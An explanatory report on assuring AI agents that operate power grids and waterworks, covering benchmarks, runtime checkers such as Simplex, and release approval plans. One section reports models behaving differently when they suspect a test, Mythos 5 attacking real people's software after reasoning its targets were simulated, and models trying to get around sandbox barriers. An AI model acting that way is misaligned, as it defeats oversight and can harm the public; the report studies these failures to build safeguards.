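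The results, averaged over eight variants of the network's load and generation, favour a very simple method:

| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found and reported | Severity of the worst pair checked, against the true worst |
|---|---|---|
| Check the most heavily loaded lines first | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% | 90% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% |
| Command-R | 2% | 96% |
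| Mistral-Nemo | 1% | 83% |

Command-R checked 13% of the worst pairs, but in seven of the eight variants it never submitted a report. Mistral-Nemo stopped after an average of 28 calculations. None of the language models tried to fix the overloads, although they had a tool for it. The last column is a poor measure of skill because random choice scores 93%.

The most relevant measure for safety is the "false-safe rate", the share of dangerous cases that an agent fails to report with evidence. Mylonas and colleagues define it but leave it out of their results table. It would have been of little use in this pilot, because 52 pairs count as dangerous and a report can list only 20, so even a perfect agent would miss 62%. The pilot also uses a simplified power-flow model that has no voltage limits and can't detect a voltage collapse.

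A companion benchmark, *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, covers the seconds after a fault. Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) ran each AI model ten times on the same cases. In the first task, the agent must repair a computer model of a solar plant that fails all eight of its quality tests. The agent may change only four control settings and has five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine.

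In the second task, the agent estimates which of ten short circuits are most dangerous, simulates the worst three and tests possible remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, Haiku in seven and a small Qwen model in none. Most of Haiku's and Qwen's failures came from trouble operating the simulation software.

A model that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed every time in about one of every eighteen sets of ten runs. With 95% confidence, ten successes out of ten show only that the failure rate is below 26%. Because all ten runs repeat the same problem, they measure how consistent the model is on that problem, not how it would perform on another grid.

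The errors in the estimates matter more than their size suggests. For one short circuit, the lowest voltage in the network was 66% of normal, and all five models that completed the task estimated between 68% and 72%. Zhang and colleagues describe such errors as small, which is fair for ranking. But every model made the grid look healthier than it was, so taking a vote among them would not have corrected the error.

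*PowerBench* (2026), which tests how agents find and interpret data from grid equipment, reports that current models do reasonably well with one device and struggle when the answer involves several. Many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those in the two PowerAgentBench papers, so the scores are probably out of date. A utility would have to rerun the tests for each release anyway, and none of them covers water treatment.

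### Rare conditions and wrong simulators

Suppose a flood that changes the river's chemistry comes once every ten years on average. A plant that runs one release of an agent for three months has about a 2.5% chance of encountering such a flood, so a record with no failures is almost entirely evidence of how the agent handles ordinary weather. Testers can simulate 10,000 floods in an afternoon. If the agent handles all of them without failing, the rule of three puts its failure rate in simulated floods below 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

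The bound applies only to the simulator. Suppose that in one real flood in a hundred, the water behaves so differently from the simulation that a dose the simulator accepts would be dangerous. The agent may then fail in 1% of real floods, and a million more simulated runs without a failure would not reduce that figure. Simulators are also least reliable for rare events, where testers need them most, because engineers tune them with past measurements and have few from rare events.

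Another weakness of grid simulators is that manufacturers often keep the exact models of their equipment secret. *TuneBench* (Tessitore, 2026) describes how grid operators then adjust the settings of a stand-in model until it reproduces measurements from compliance tests. The stand-in may still respond differently from the real equipment to a disturbance that the tests didn't include. In *TuneBench*, AI agents make these adjustments. If a utility used one agent to tune the simulator and a related agent to plan actions in it, errors in the simulator and the plan could hide each other.

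### Models that suspect a test

All of these calculations assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in service, but recent models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. AISI's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

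A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment, but it suggests that a property testers relied on in one release, similar behaviour whether or not the model is told it is being tested, had disappeared in the next.

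*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports a gap in the other direction. All six models responded worse to warnings and restrictions during long tasks in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, and a wrong explanation moved the results the opposite way from a correct one. A test can therefore make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending partly on what the model infers about the test's purpose, so no fixed correction would turn a test score into a failure rate for the plant.

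The opposite mistake, treating a real situation as a test, may be more dangerous in a control room. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which the model attacked real people's software during an AISI security exercise. In replays, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. An agent that has spent months in simulated waterworks might reason the same way about a real one, especially when the readings look unusual, which is when a mistake would do the most harm.

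Shadow operation, in which the agent runs on live data but its outputs have no effect, removes many of the clues that it is being tested, because the readings are real and arrive at their normal pace. The remaining clue is that the plant does not respond to the agent. If the agent keeps raising the chlorine dose and the chlorine level never responds, it has good evidence that it is not connected to the pump.

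## Can a fixed checker carry the safety argument while the model changes?

Three months of testing is too little to support a strong safety claim about a release. A utility can avoid part of this problem by making its safety argument depend less on the release. In this approach, which engineers call runtime assurance, the utility treats the agent as untrusted and puts a simple, fixed checker between it and the plant. The checker accepts or blocks each action the agent proposes. If the agent is heading towards danger, a conventional controller takes over.

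### A design for changing software safely

The Simplex architecture, the best-known form of runtime assurance, began as a way to upgrade control software in working plants. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had improved a process on a pilot plant, mainly with new set-points and a small change to the sequence. The line manager refused to install the improvement because the technician who wrote the PLC programs had left and the last attempt to modify them had stopped production.

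Critical systems often guarded against computer failure by running copies of a program on several computers and following the majority, which made upgrades harder. If engineers upgraded only a minority of the computers, the old version outvoted the new one, however good the new one was. If they upgraded the majority, a bug in the new version made the whole system fail.

Simplex replaces the vote with an unequal arrangement of four parts:

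- The untrusted controller does the daily work, and engineers may replace it at any time.
- A monitor tracks the state of the plant.
- A switching rule decides whose commands reach the plant.
- The trusted fallback is a simpler controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified.

For an AI agent, the monitor and the switching rule together make up the checker. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a computer that balanced an upright pendulum. Audience members could rewrite the control program while it ran and insert any bugs they liked without making the control worse. *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

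The untrusted controller can also be a person. Since 2014, some F-16 fighters have carried a system that predicts whether the aircraft can still pull up in time and takes control if it is about to be too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft dived more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The system, which needed no information about why the pilot had stopped flying, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

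### The condition for safety

The fallback must be able to reach a safe state from every state that the checker permits. Keeping the plant within its limits at each moment is not enough, because it may already be too late to prevent a failure. For example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not crashed, but it cannot stop in time.

Let x be the state of the plant, A the set of allowed states, and φ(t, x) the state that the plant reaches if the fallback runs for a time t, starting from x. B is a smaller set of states, inside A, in which the fallback can hold the plant indefinitely. A state x is recoverable if, for some time T:

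φ(t, x) ∈ A for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) ∈ B

The checker accepts an action only if it predicts that the plant will stay within A until the next check and be in a recoverable state at that point. If the agent's next proposal fails this test, the fallback takes over from a state it can handle. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the plant stays safe whatever the agent proposes, as long as the predictions are right.

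Suppose a water tank has a floor area of 200 square metres. The level must stay between 1 metre, the reserve for firefighting, and 5 metres, where the tank overflows. Customers draw between 100 and 300 cubic metres an hour, and the pumps can deliver up to 400. The agent chooses the pumping rate, and the checker runs every five minutes. The fallback starts all the pumps when the level is low, which takes 20 minutes, and stops them when it is high, which takes two minutes.

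| Agent's proposal | Worst case | Change before the next check | Change while the fallback takes effect | Checker accepts if the level is now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps off | 300 m³ an hour leaves, none arrives | Falls 0.125 m | Falls 0.5 m | At least 1.625 m |
| Full pumping | 400 m³ an hour arrives, 100 leaves | Rises 0.125 m | Rises 0.05 m | At most 4.825 m |

The agent can operate freely between those two levels, for example by pumping at night when electricity is cheap. A level of 1.1 metres with the pumps off is allowed but not recoverable, because the spare 10 centimetres would last four minutes and the pumps need 20 minutes.

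The calculation depends on the plant as well as the software. If a pump breaks and the others can deliver only 250 cubic metres an hour, the level keeps falling by up to 25 centimetres an hour even after the fallback starts them. No starting level is then high enough to be safe indefinitely, so a tank checker needs data on which pumps are available. More generally, a physical failure can change the plant so much that the original fallback no longer works. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, addresses this weakness.

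### Filters that adjust a command

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to another, which can wear out equipment. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It is a formula b(x) that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter requires:

rate of change of b ≥ −α × b

The constant α is positive. The closer the plant is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge it may go no further. Among the commands that satisfy this rule, the filter picks the one closest to the command the agent proposed.

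Suppose the tank's pumps are already running and can change speed within seconds. The engineers set the edge at 1.5 metres, so b is the level minus 1.5. With α = 1 per hour and the highest demand, the rule becomes:

pumping rate ≥ 300 − 200 × (level − 1.5)

At 3 metres the agent may stop pumping. At 2 metres the rate must be at least 200 cubic metres an hour, so if the agent asks for 120, the filter sends 200. At 1.5 metres the pumps must match the highest demand. With α = 3 the filter would not intervene until the level fell below 2 metres, but it would then raise the minimum rate more steeply as the level dropped.

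The rule works only if some permitted command always exists, which holds here because the pumps can deliver 400. Hobbs and colleagues say the main difficulty is finding a large region with this property, which gets harder as the plant gets more complex. The method is also better suited to quantities that vary smoothly than to circuit breakers, which are either open or closed. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) handles switching by simulating each proposed action. If the simulation shows an overloaded line, the checker searches a small, prepared set of alternatives for a safe one that changes as few controls as possible.

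### What the certificate attaches to

The checker needs no information about how the agent reached its proposal. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers don't have to repeat the checker's verification when the untrusted controller changes. At the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that anyone can use over the internet, users submit their own control programs for a group of small robots. A barrier-function filter prevents collisions, so the staff don't verify these programs, even though each one is in effect a new release from an unknown supplier.

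Aviation has a published standard for this approach. The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), gave manufacturers guidance on proving to an aviation authority that runtime assurance constrains a drone's behaviour. The current edition, F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers functions not developed to aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf commercial ones. ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring such functions during design. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a group that included FAA and Boeing staff, explained the reasoning behind the revision in a paper.

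The need for rigour shifts from the agent to the checker and fallback. ASTM requires both to meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment, so if the hazard calls for Level A, they need Level A evidence. This is realistic for a tank, because the checker is a pair of inequalities and a second engineer can review every line. A utility's certificate could then specify the versions of the checker, the fallback, the limits and the assumptions about the plant, but not the version of the agent, so releasing a new agent four times a year would not invalidate it.

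The guarantee holds only if every command passes through the checker and the checker runs correctly. An agent that can log in to a PLC directly can bypass the checker. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the checker and the fallback on a separate chip, so a fault or intruder in the main computer can't alter them.

No real checker is perfect, so the quality of the release still matters. As with a safety instrumented system, the more often a release creates danger, the more often the checker will miss it. Hobbs and colleagues likewise don't think runtime assurance replaces the need for some confidence in the untrusted controller. They also advise against using it where a simple controller would do. A float switch can keep a tank from running dry, so the agent is worth using only if it saves enough on electricity.

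### A checker for the power grid

For a grid, the checker has to predict how power will flow after each action. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, built one for a standard test network with 14 buses and 20 lines. It accepts four kinds of command: change a generator's output, open a line, cut some customers' load, or do nothing. For each proposal it runs a simplified power-flow calculation and releases the action only if:

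- the command has the right format;
- the network stays connected;
- no line or generator exceeds its limit;
- the load cut stays within a fixed budget.

Otherwise it does nothing and calls an operator or a separately certified controller.

In 500 trials, a random source proposed 421 unsafe actions, and the checker released none of them. Checking only the format would have let all 421 through. The checker typically took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

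The result shows that the program applied its own rule correctly. Rafy used the same network model to decide which actions were unsafe and which to block, so the two sets had to match. The experiment used no language model, and the proposals came from a random-number generator set to choose unsafe actions 84% of the time.

A second experiment gave the checker wrong information. When the measured load at each bus was off by up to 20%, the checker accepted 5.6% of the unsafe actions. When the lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed, it accepted 30%, and at 5% less it still accepted 10%. Errors in the loads partly cancel out, whereas overstated line ratings all err in the same direction. Overstated ratings are plausible, since a line can carry less on a hot, still day. The utility could enter lower ratings as a precaution, but the checker would then block some safe actions.

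The rule is also weaker than the Simplex condition because it tests whether the next state is allowed, not whether a fallback could recover from it. A series of allowed steps might leave the grid with no safe next move. Rafy notes that the study does not cover sequences of actions, voltage limits or cascading failures.

### When the checker and the agent share their data

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) examines the problem of wrong information more closely. In its simulation, an operator has limited the output of solar installations on a local network and receives requests to raise it. Too much solar power can push the voltage above its limit. The operator's model of the network is separate from the simulated true network, so the records can be wrong without the operator knowing. Xia tested 1,654 requests, all close to the voltage limit.

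The most troublesome errors were in the phase records. Local networks carry power on three phases, and a small solar installation usually connects to one of them. If the records name the wrong phase, the checker adds the installation's voltage rise to the wrong phase. An agent that uses the same records makes the same mistake, so agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right.

Xia added two sources of evidence to the checker. It now reads the actual voltage from up to four customers' meters and adds the predicted rise. It can also carry out a quarter or half of the request as a trial and compare the measured change with the prediction.

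| Checker | Unsafe requests approved when a phase record is wrong | Safe requests rejected when all data are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 3% |
| Standard, with a 0.5% voltage margin | 13% | 51% |
| With meter readings | 28% | 21% |
| With a trial step | 21% | 3% |
| With both | 12% | 22% |

The trial step halved the unsafe approvals without rejecting more safe requests. A wider margin was about as effective as the two additions together but rejected half of the safe requests. When data was deliberately falsified, the standard checker approved 95% of unsafe requests. The improved checker approved 3%, or 20% when the falsification was tailored to it.

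The remaining 12% were missed partly because the utility's list of which meter is on which phase comes from the same faulty records, so the meters are not fully independent of those records. In many of these cases, the trial step was also too small for the discrepancy to stand out from measurement noise. A larger step would reveal more, but it could itself push the voltage over the limit.

The 22% figure applies only to safe requests within 1% of the limit. Further from the limit, the improved checker almost never rejects a safe request. Frequent false alarms would still be a hazard, because people switch off protection that annoys them. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

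Xia also gave the checker to language models as a tool. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them, although neither was required to. Making it compulsory did not reduce voltage violations. Out of 164 unsafe cases for each model, violations went from 10 to 12 for Haiku and from 11 to 14 for Sonnet. Nearly all of these violations came from actions that the checker had wrongly approved.

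The check is still worth making compulsory, because the next model release may behave differently. Xia ran a simple script that never consulted the checker. It caused 72 violations when the check was optional. When the check was compulsory, it caused none, but none of its requests went through. In a separate test with wrong phase records, three models caused 5 violations in 69 unsafe cases without special instructions, 7 with the checking procedure in their prompt, and 1 when the check was enforced from outside the model. These numbers are small, but they give no reason to rely on instructions instead of enforcement.

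A checker for a water tank can have the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the agent and the checker both read one level sensor, and it sticks at 3 metres, the checker will accept "pumps off" until the tank is empty. Flow meters can provide independent evidence. With the pumps off and 200 cubic metres an hour leaving, the level should fall by a metre an hour, so a reading that stays at 3 metres must be wrong.

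These experiments also show that a checker is only partly fixed, because its data has to change even if its program stays the same for years. Each time a utility builds a line, moves a customer to another phase or replaces a transformer, someone has to update the checker's network model, and a mistake there weakens the protection even if the agent has not changed. The utility therefore needs change control for the checker's data at least as much as for the agent.

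### What a checker leaves uncovered

A checker enforces only the limits that someone has written down. The tank checker would let an agent start and stop a pump every five minutes because the level stays in range, even though such frequent cycling can overheat the motor and send pressure surges through old pipes. Restricting the agent to a short list of commands reduces the problem, because engineers can study four kinds of action thoroughly but not everything a language model might type. They can also add a limit after each near miss, but every addition changes the checker and must itself be verified. Neither measure guarantees that the list of hazards is complete.

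Harm can also come from doing nothing. If a line is overloaded and the checker blocks the agent's remedy, the line stays overloaded. An agent that never proposes anything would pass every check. The Simplex design handles this well by running the checker on a clock and treating "leave everything as it is" as one more proposal. In the tank example, the checker tests the pumps' current setting every five minutes, whether or not the agent has sent a command, and the fallback eventually takes control from a silent agent.

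Slow harms are harder to deal with. Chlorine reacts with natural matter in the water to form by-products that are harmful over years of exposure, so doses that are acceptable each hour can add up to too much over a year. A fallback can't undo exposure that has already happened. The checker can partly address this by treating the long-term limit as a budget and tightening the permitted dose as the plant uses it up. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes a similar approach for vehicles. Its filter tests whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its route within its remaining budget, whereas earlier filters concentrated on immediate dangers such as collisions. But a budget works only if the plant can measure the harm. If a change in water chemistry makes old pipes release lead, the lead appears at customers' taps, and the utility may learn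 of it from laboratory samples weeks later.

Some plants cannot reach a safe state quickly. At a waterworks, stopping the chlorine pump prevents an overdose but lets untreated water into the network. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a recovery controller, which handles an emergency and hands control back, from a reversionary controller, which takes over the rest of the job. A waterworks needs a reversionary controller that can run the plant for days, such as a conventional controller that adds a fixed, cautious dose of chlorine per unit of flow.

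*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative for systems that have no simple fallback. The checker tests a complete recovery plan at each step, so nobody has to verify the fallback in advance. If a new plan fails, the system follows the last one that passed. An agent could then propose a recovery plan along with each pump schedule. This method relies even more on accurate predictions, because the checker has to simulate the whole recovery, and prediction errors grow with its length.

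Common-cause failure threatens all these arrangements. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately from one specification and ran them on a million test cases. As Xia notes, independently developed versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to go wrong on the same difficult inputs. If a model related to the agent wrote the checker's code, the agent and checker may share mistakes in the same way.

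One answer is to use different methods and sensors for the two parts, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends for systems that learn. Sha's later paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, argues that diversity matters less than a simple, reliable core, according to a summary by Foo. The tank checker meets that standard because an engineer can verify its two inequalities by hand. A grid checker needs a power-flow solver and records of thousands of devices, so a shared mistake could go unnoticed in many more places.

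## How could a new release be approved without starting again?

A checker limits the damage a bad release can do, but the release still determines how often the checker and the safety system have to act. Utilities therefore need a way to approve releases, and they may have little time to approve each one. At its 2026 GRAINS workshop, Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, told participants that frameworks for operational technology (OT) assume one update a year, but "now you might get three a week".

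At that pace, each release would run for 56 hours. By the rule of three, a run of that length without failures at one site would rule out only failure rates above about one every 19 hours. Most of the evidence for a release would have to come from earlier releases, so somebody has to decide in advance which evidence carries over and what needs testing again.

### A change plan agreed in advance

Medical regulators have the most developed answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of an AI device submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new submission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA introduced the idea in 2019 and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022.

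FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan in detail, and the current edition, from August 2025, keeps the same three:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It says how often they will come, and whether every device gets the same change or each site gets its own.
- The modification protocol says how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It fixes the pass marks before anyone has seen a result.
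- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The protocol should compare a modified device with both the original and the most recent version. If the manufacturer compared each release only with its predecessor and tolerated a loss of one percentage point each time, the losses could add up to eight points over eight releases without any release failing a test.

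The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with invented devices. A waterworks could draw the same lines for a chlorine-dosing agent that prepares each dose for an operator to approve:

| What happens at the waterworks | Result under the plan | Comparable FDA example |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version meets every criterion | Install it and keep the records | A patient monitor gives fewer false alarms and detects as many emergencies |
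| Staff have to judge the results by a different standard from the one in the plan | Seek new approval | The maker of ventilator-settings software uses a different reference standard |
| The new version can also predict burst pipes, and the utility wants to use this | Seek new approval | The monitor can now predict an emergency before it starts |
| The utility wants the agent to act without an operator's approval | Seek new approval | Skin-lesion software goes directly to patients instead of to clinicians |

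If a new version misses a pass mark and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, it has to record the failure and leave the change out. A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally breaks the law, even if the changed device works well.

### How the plans have worked so far

The FDA authorised the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), but few manufacturers have one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 17%, had a plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) also found that most manufacturers don't use them and describes this as a "missed opportunity", according to Eglovitch's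 *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026).

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update, made under a plan, to Fibresolve, software that reads chest scans to help diagnose a lung disease. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to version 1 if those details are missing. The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients with established diagnoses. The plan had specified in advance that version 2 must not perform worse than version 1 by 10 percentage points or more.

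Version 2 found 44.6% of the patients with the disease, compared with 41.0% for version 1, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, compared with 86.6%. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients. The published percentages imply that version 2 was right on eight of them and version 1 on two.

The comparison took little work because the company already had the cases. It also narrowed the changes to ten patients, whom a doctor could review one by one. The pass mark was lenient, though. Version 1 found 41% of the patients, and a version that found 32% would still be within the margin. A margin this wide would be useless for dangerous dosing errors, which should be far rarer than one in a hundred.

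### Foreseen changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea in much less detail. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the provider defined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation, but that the Act doesn't specify how precisely the provider must define them.

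The exemption is written for systems that continue to learn after sale. It's less clear whether installing a supplier's next model counts as a predetermined change, since nobody outside the supplier knows what that model will be like. For infrastructure, the provider also assesses its own system, so the same company would write the plan, run the tests and decide whether the change was within it. The FDA, by contrast, reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it.

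### Which parts of a safety case survive a new release?

A change plan says which tests to repeat. To work out why those tests and not others, engineers need to see which claims about safety depend on the model. They can show this by writing the safety case as a tree, in which each claim rests on the claims or evidence below it. Here is a small one for an agent that sets the chlorine dose by itself within limits:

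| Claim | Evidence | After a new model release |
|---|---|---|
| **A. Customers get safe water while the agent sets the dose** | Claims B to E | Suspended until B to E all hold |
| B. The pump never receives a dose outside the limits | Tests of the PLC, which rejects such values | Survives |
| C. The agent can't reach the pump any other way | Network settings and attempts to break through them | Settings survive; repeat the attempts with the new model |
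| D. The conventional controller can take over and run the plant for days | Monthly drills | Survives |
| E. The agent rarely chooses a harmful dose within the limits | Tests and service record of the old release | Invalid until the new release has its own evidence |

Part of the evidence for claim C has to be gathered again because releases differ in how they try to get around barriers, as Anthropic's sandbox tests showed. A network that stopped the old model's attempts may have a gap that the new model finds.

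The tree is only useful if its branches are separate. In a modular safety case, engineers write down what each branch guarantees to the others and what it assumes about them. The PLC branch might guarantee a dose between 0.5 and 2 milligrams per litre, assuming that the flow meter is right and that commands arrive no more than once every five minutes. A new release that sends ten commands a minute breaks this assumption, so engineers must reopen the PLC branch even though nobody has changed the PLC. Boeing missed this kind of dependency when it gave MCAS more authority but kept the old hazard rating.

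Engineers can also attach live measurements to the claims, as UL 4600 does for driverless cars. Suppose the PLC rejected an average of two of the old release's proposals a week, and the utility suspends the new release if it has six rejected in one week. If rejections occur independently, a new release with the same average would reach six about once in 60 weeks. A release with three times that average would have a 55% chance of reaching six in its first week and a 91% chance of doing so within three weeks. The count does not detect harmful doses inside the PLC's limits, which need their own indicator, such as chlorine readings further down the pipe.

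*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a way to keep safety cases for the most capable AI models up to date. The system stores the safety case in a form that software can check and links its claims to performance indicators. When a measurement crosses its threshold or the model changes, the software flags the affected claims and people revise the argument. The paper demonstrates the system on a template for arguing that a model doesn't give cyber attackers dangerous help. The software can find claims whose evidence is out of date, but it can't check whether the original argument was sound.

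The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. Suppliers that sign it commit to updating their safety report on a model if they have reason to think the report's justification no longer holds. The full reports go to the EU's AI Office, so a utility can't count on seeing them.

### A release procedure for a utility

With a plan and an argument tree in place, a utility could handle a new model release in seven steps:

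1. **Notice.** The supplier says what is changing and when, and keeps the old version available in the meantime.
2. **Impact analysis.** Engineers go through the argument tree and mark the claims that need new evidence. If the change is outside the plan, they stop and seek new approval.
3. **Fixed regression tests.** The agent works through a library of difficult cases with known right answers.
4. **Comparison on recorded data.** The old and new versions receive the same past readings, and engineers examine the differences.
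5. **Shadow operation.** The new version runs on live data while the old one keeps control.
6. **Staggered rollout.** The new version takes over at one plant, then at a few, then at the rest.
7. **Return.** Staff can restore the old version at any time, and they have practised doing so.

The regression library might include a stuck analyser, a flood, a missing reading and a maintenance note in which an attacker has hidden instructions. Because the model's answers vary, each case needs many runs. If the agent passes all 300 runs of a case, engineers can say with 95% confidence that it fails that case less than 1% of the time. Some cases should stay secret from the agent's vendor, who could otherwise tune the agent to pass them.

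Approval also depends on who or what checks the new version's answers. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends replaying recorded faults at every update and accepting the new version only if a separate validator approves its actions, regardless of wording. It also suggests keeping the output format fixed, since a new model is more likely to break the format than to reason worse. A second language model could check free-text answers, but its reliability would need evidence too. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), FDA guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for language models used as judges.

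For the comparison on recorded data, suppose engineers draw 3,000 moments at random from the past year. They first run the old version twice on each moment to see how often its own outputs differ. If they differ in 30 cases, and the new version's outputs differ from the old version's in 90, roughly 60 of those differences come from the release. Engineers then have to judge 90 cases instead of 3,000. If the two versions' outputs had matched every time, the true rate of difference would probably be below one in 1,000. For an agent that sets a dose every five minutes, that limit is about one differing dose every three and a half days.

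Both versions may share a mistake, so agreement between them doesn't prove that the new one is safe. Recorded data also can't show what would have happened after the new version made a different choice. If it would have chosen a higher dose at noon, the recorded reading at five past noon still reflects the dose the old version chose. Shadow operation has the same limitation, though it tests the new version on current conditions and on whatever the plant's documents and sensors contain that day.

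To return to the old version, the utility has to save and restore the model, the agent's memory and its instructions together. The new version may have written notes into the memory that mislead the old one, and staff may have edited the instructions to suit the new model.

If the regression tests take three days, the comparison four days, shadow operation four weeks and the first plant two weeks, the new version is ready for the second plant on day 49. If the supplier gives 60 days' notice before retiring the old version, a utility that starts on the day of the notice has 11 days left for all its other plants. After that, it can't return to the old version. The utility therefore has to start as soon as the new model comes out, without waiting for the notice.

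Idaho National Laboratory asked participants what they would do if certification took days instead of months. The regression tests and the comparison could fit into days, because computers can run them in parallel. Shadow operation and operation at the first plant can't, because engineers have to observe the agent as river conditions change over weeks. If there were three releases a week, most would have to be small changes, such as security patches. For these, engineers would repeat the quick tests and leave the slow ones until the next model release. Car makers sort their updates in a similar way under UN Regulation 156.

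The laboratory also asked whether operators could detect a failing AI, isolate it and recover without shutting down, and how much of this depended on a person being in the right place. In the procedure above, an automatic count of rejected proposals could trigger the switch to the conventional controller without an operator. If this happened at night, staff could wait until morning to choose between the old release and the new one.

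### When one release reaches many utilities

Staggering a release matters even more across utilities than within one. Suppose a release has a flaw that causes a dangerous dose once every 100 days at each site. If 1,000 waterworks install it on the same night, about ten towns will have a dangerous dose on the first day. If ten waterworks install it first and run it for 30 days, there is a 95% chance that at least one will find the flaw before the other 990 install the release.

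The danger comes from the shared cause as much as from the number of failures. A town with contaminated water can usually get tankers, laboratory time or a network connection from its neighbours. Emergency plans assume that those neighbours are unaffected, but neighbours running the same release may need help themselves on the same day.

On a power grid, simultaneous errors at many sites can cause an event that no single site could. Continental Europe's grid keeps fast-acting reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. If one release controlled 100 battery sites of 40 megawatts each and misinterpreted the same price signal at all of them, the batteries could start charging at once and draw 4,000 megawatts, more than those reserves are sized for. A checker at each site would not detect a problem, because every battery would be within its own limits.

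*Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends staged rollouts and rules, set in advance, for stopping or rolling back a release, but a single utility can't arrange this for the whole sector. The agent's vendor or a regulator would have to decide which sites get the release first, collect reports from them and have the power to halt the rollout elsewhere.

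Staggering doesn't help if the supplier of a hosted model changes a filter for all its customers at once, or if a flaw appears only in a flood that arrives after everyone has installed the release. Half of the sites could stay one release behind, so a flaw new to the latest release would reach only the other half. The supplier would then have to serve both versions for longer, and security fixes would reach some sites late.

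### Can anyone plan for changes in a general model?

Fibresolve's makers knew what they were going to change because they were making the change themselves. They added three facts about the patient to a system with one task. A utility's supplier, by contrast, may replace its entire model to make it better at programming, and the utility finds out afterwards how this affected chlorine dosing. The utility therefore seems to have no specific changes to list in a plan that requires them.

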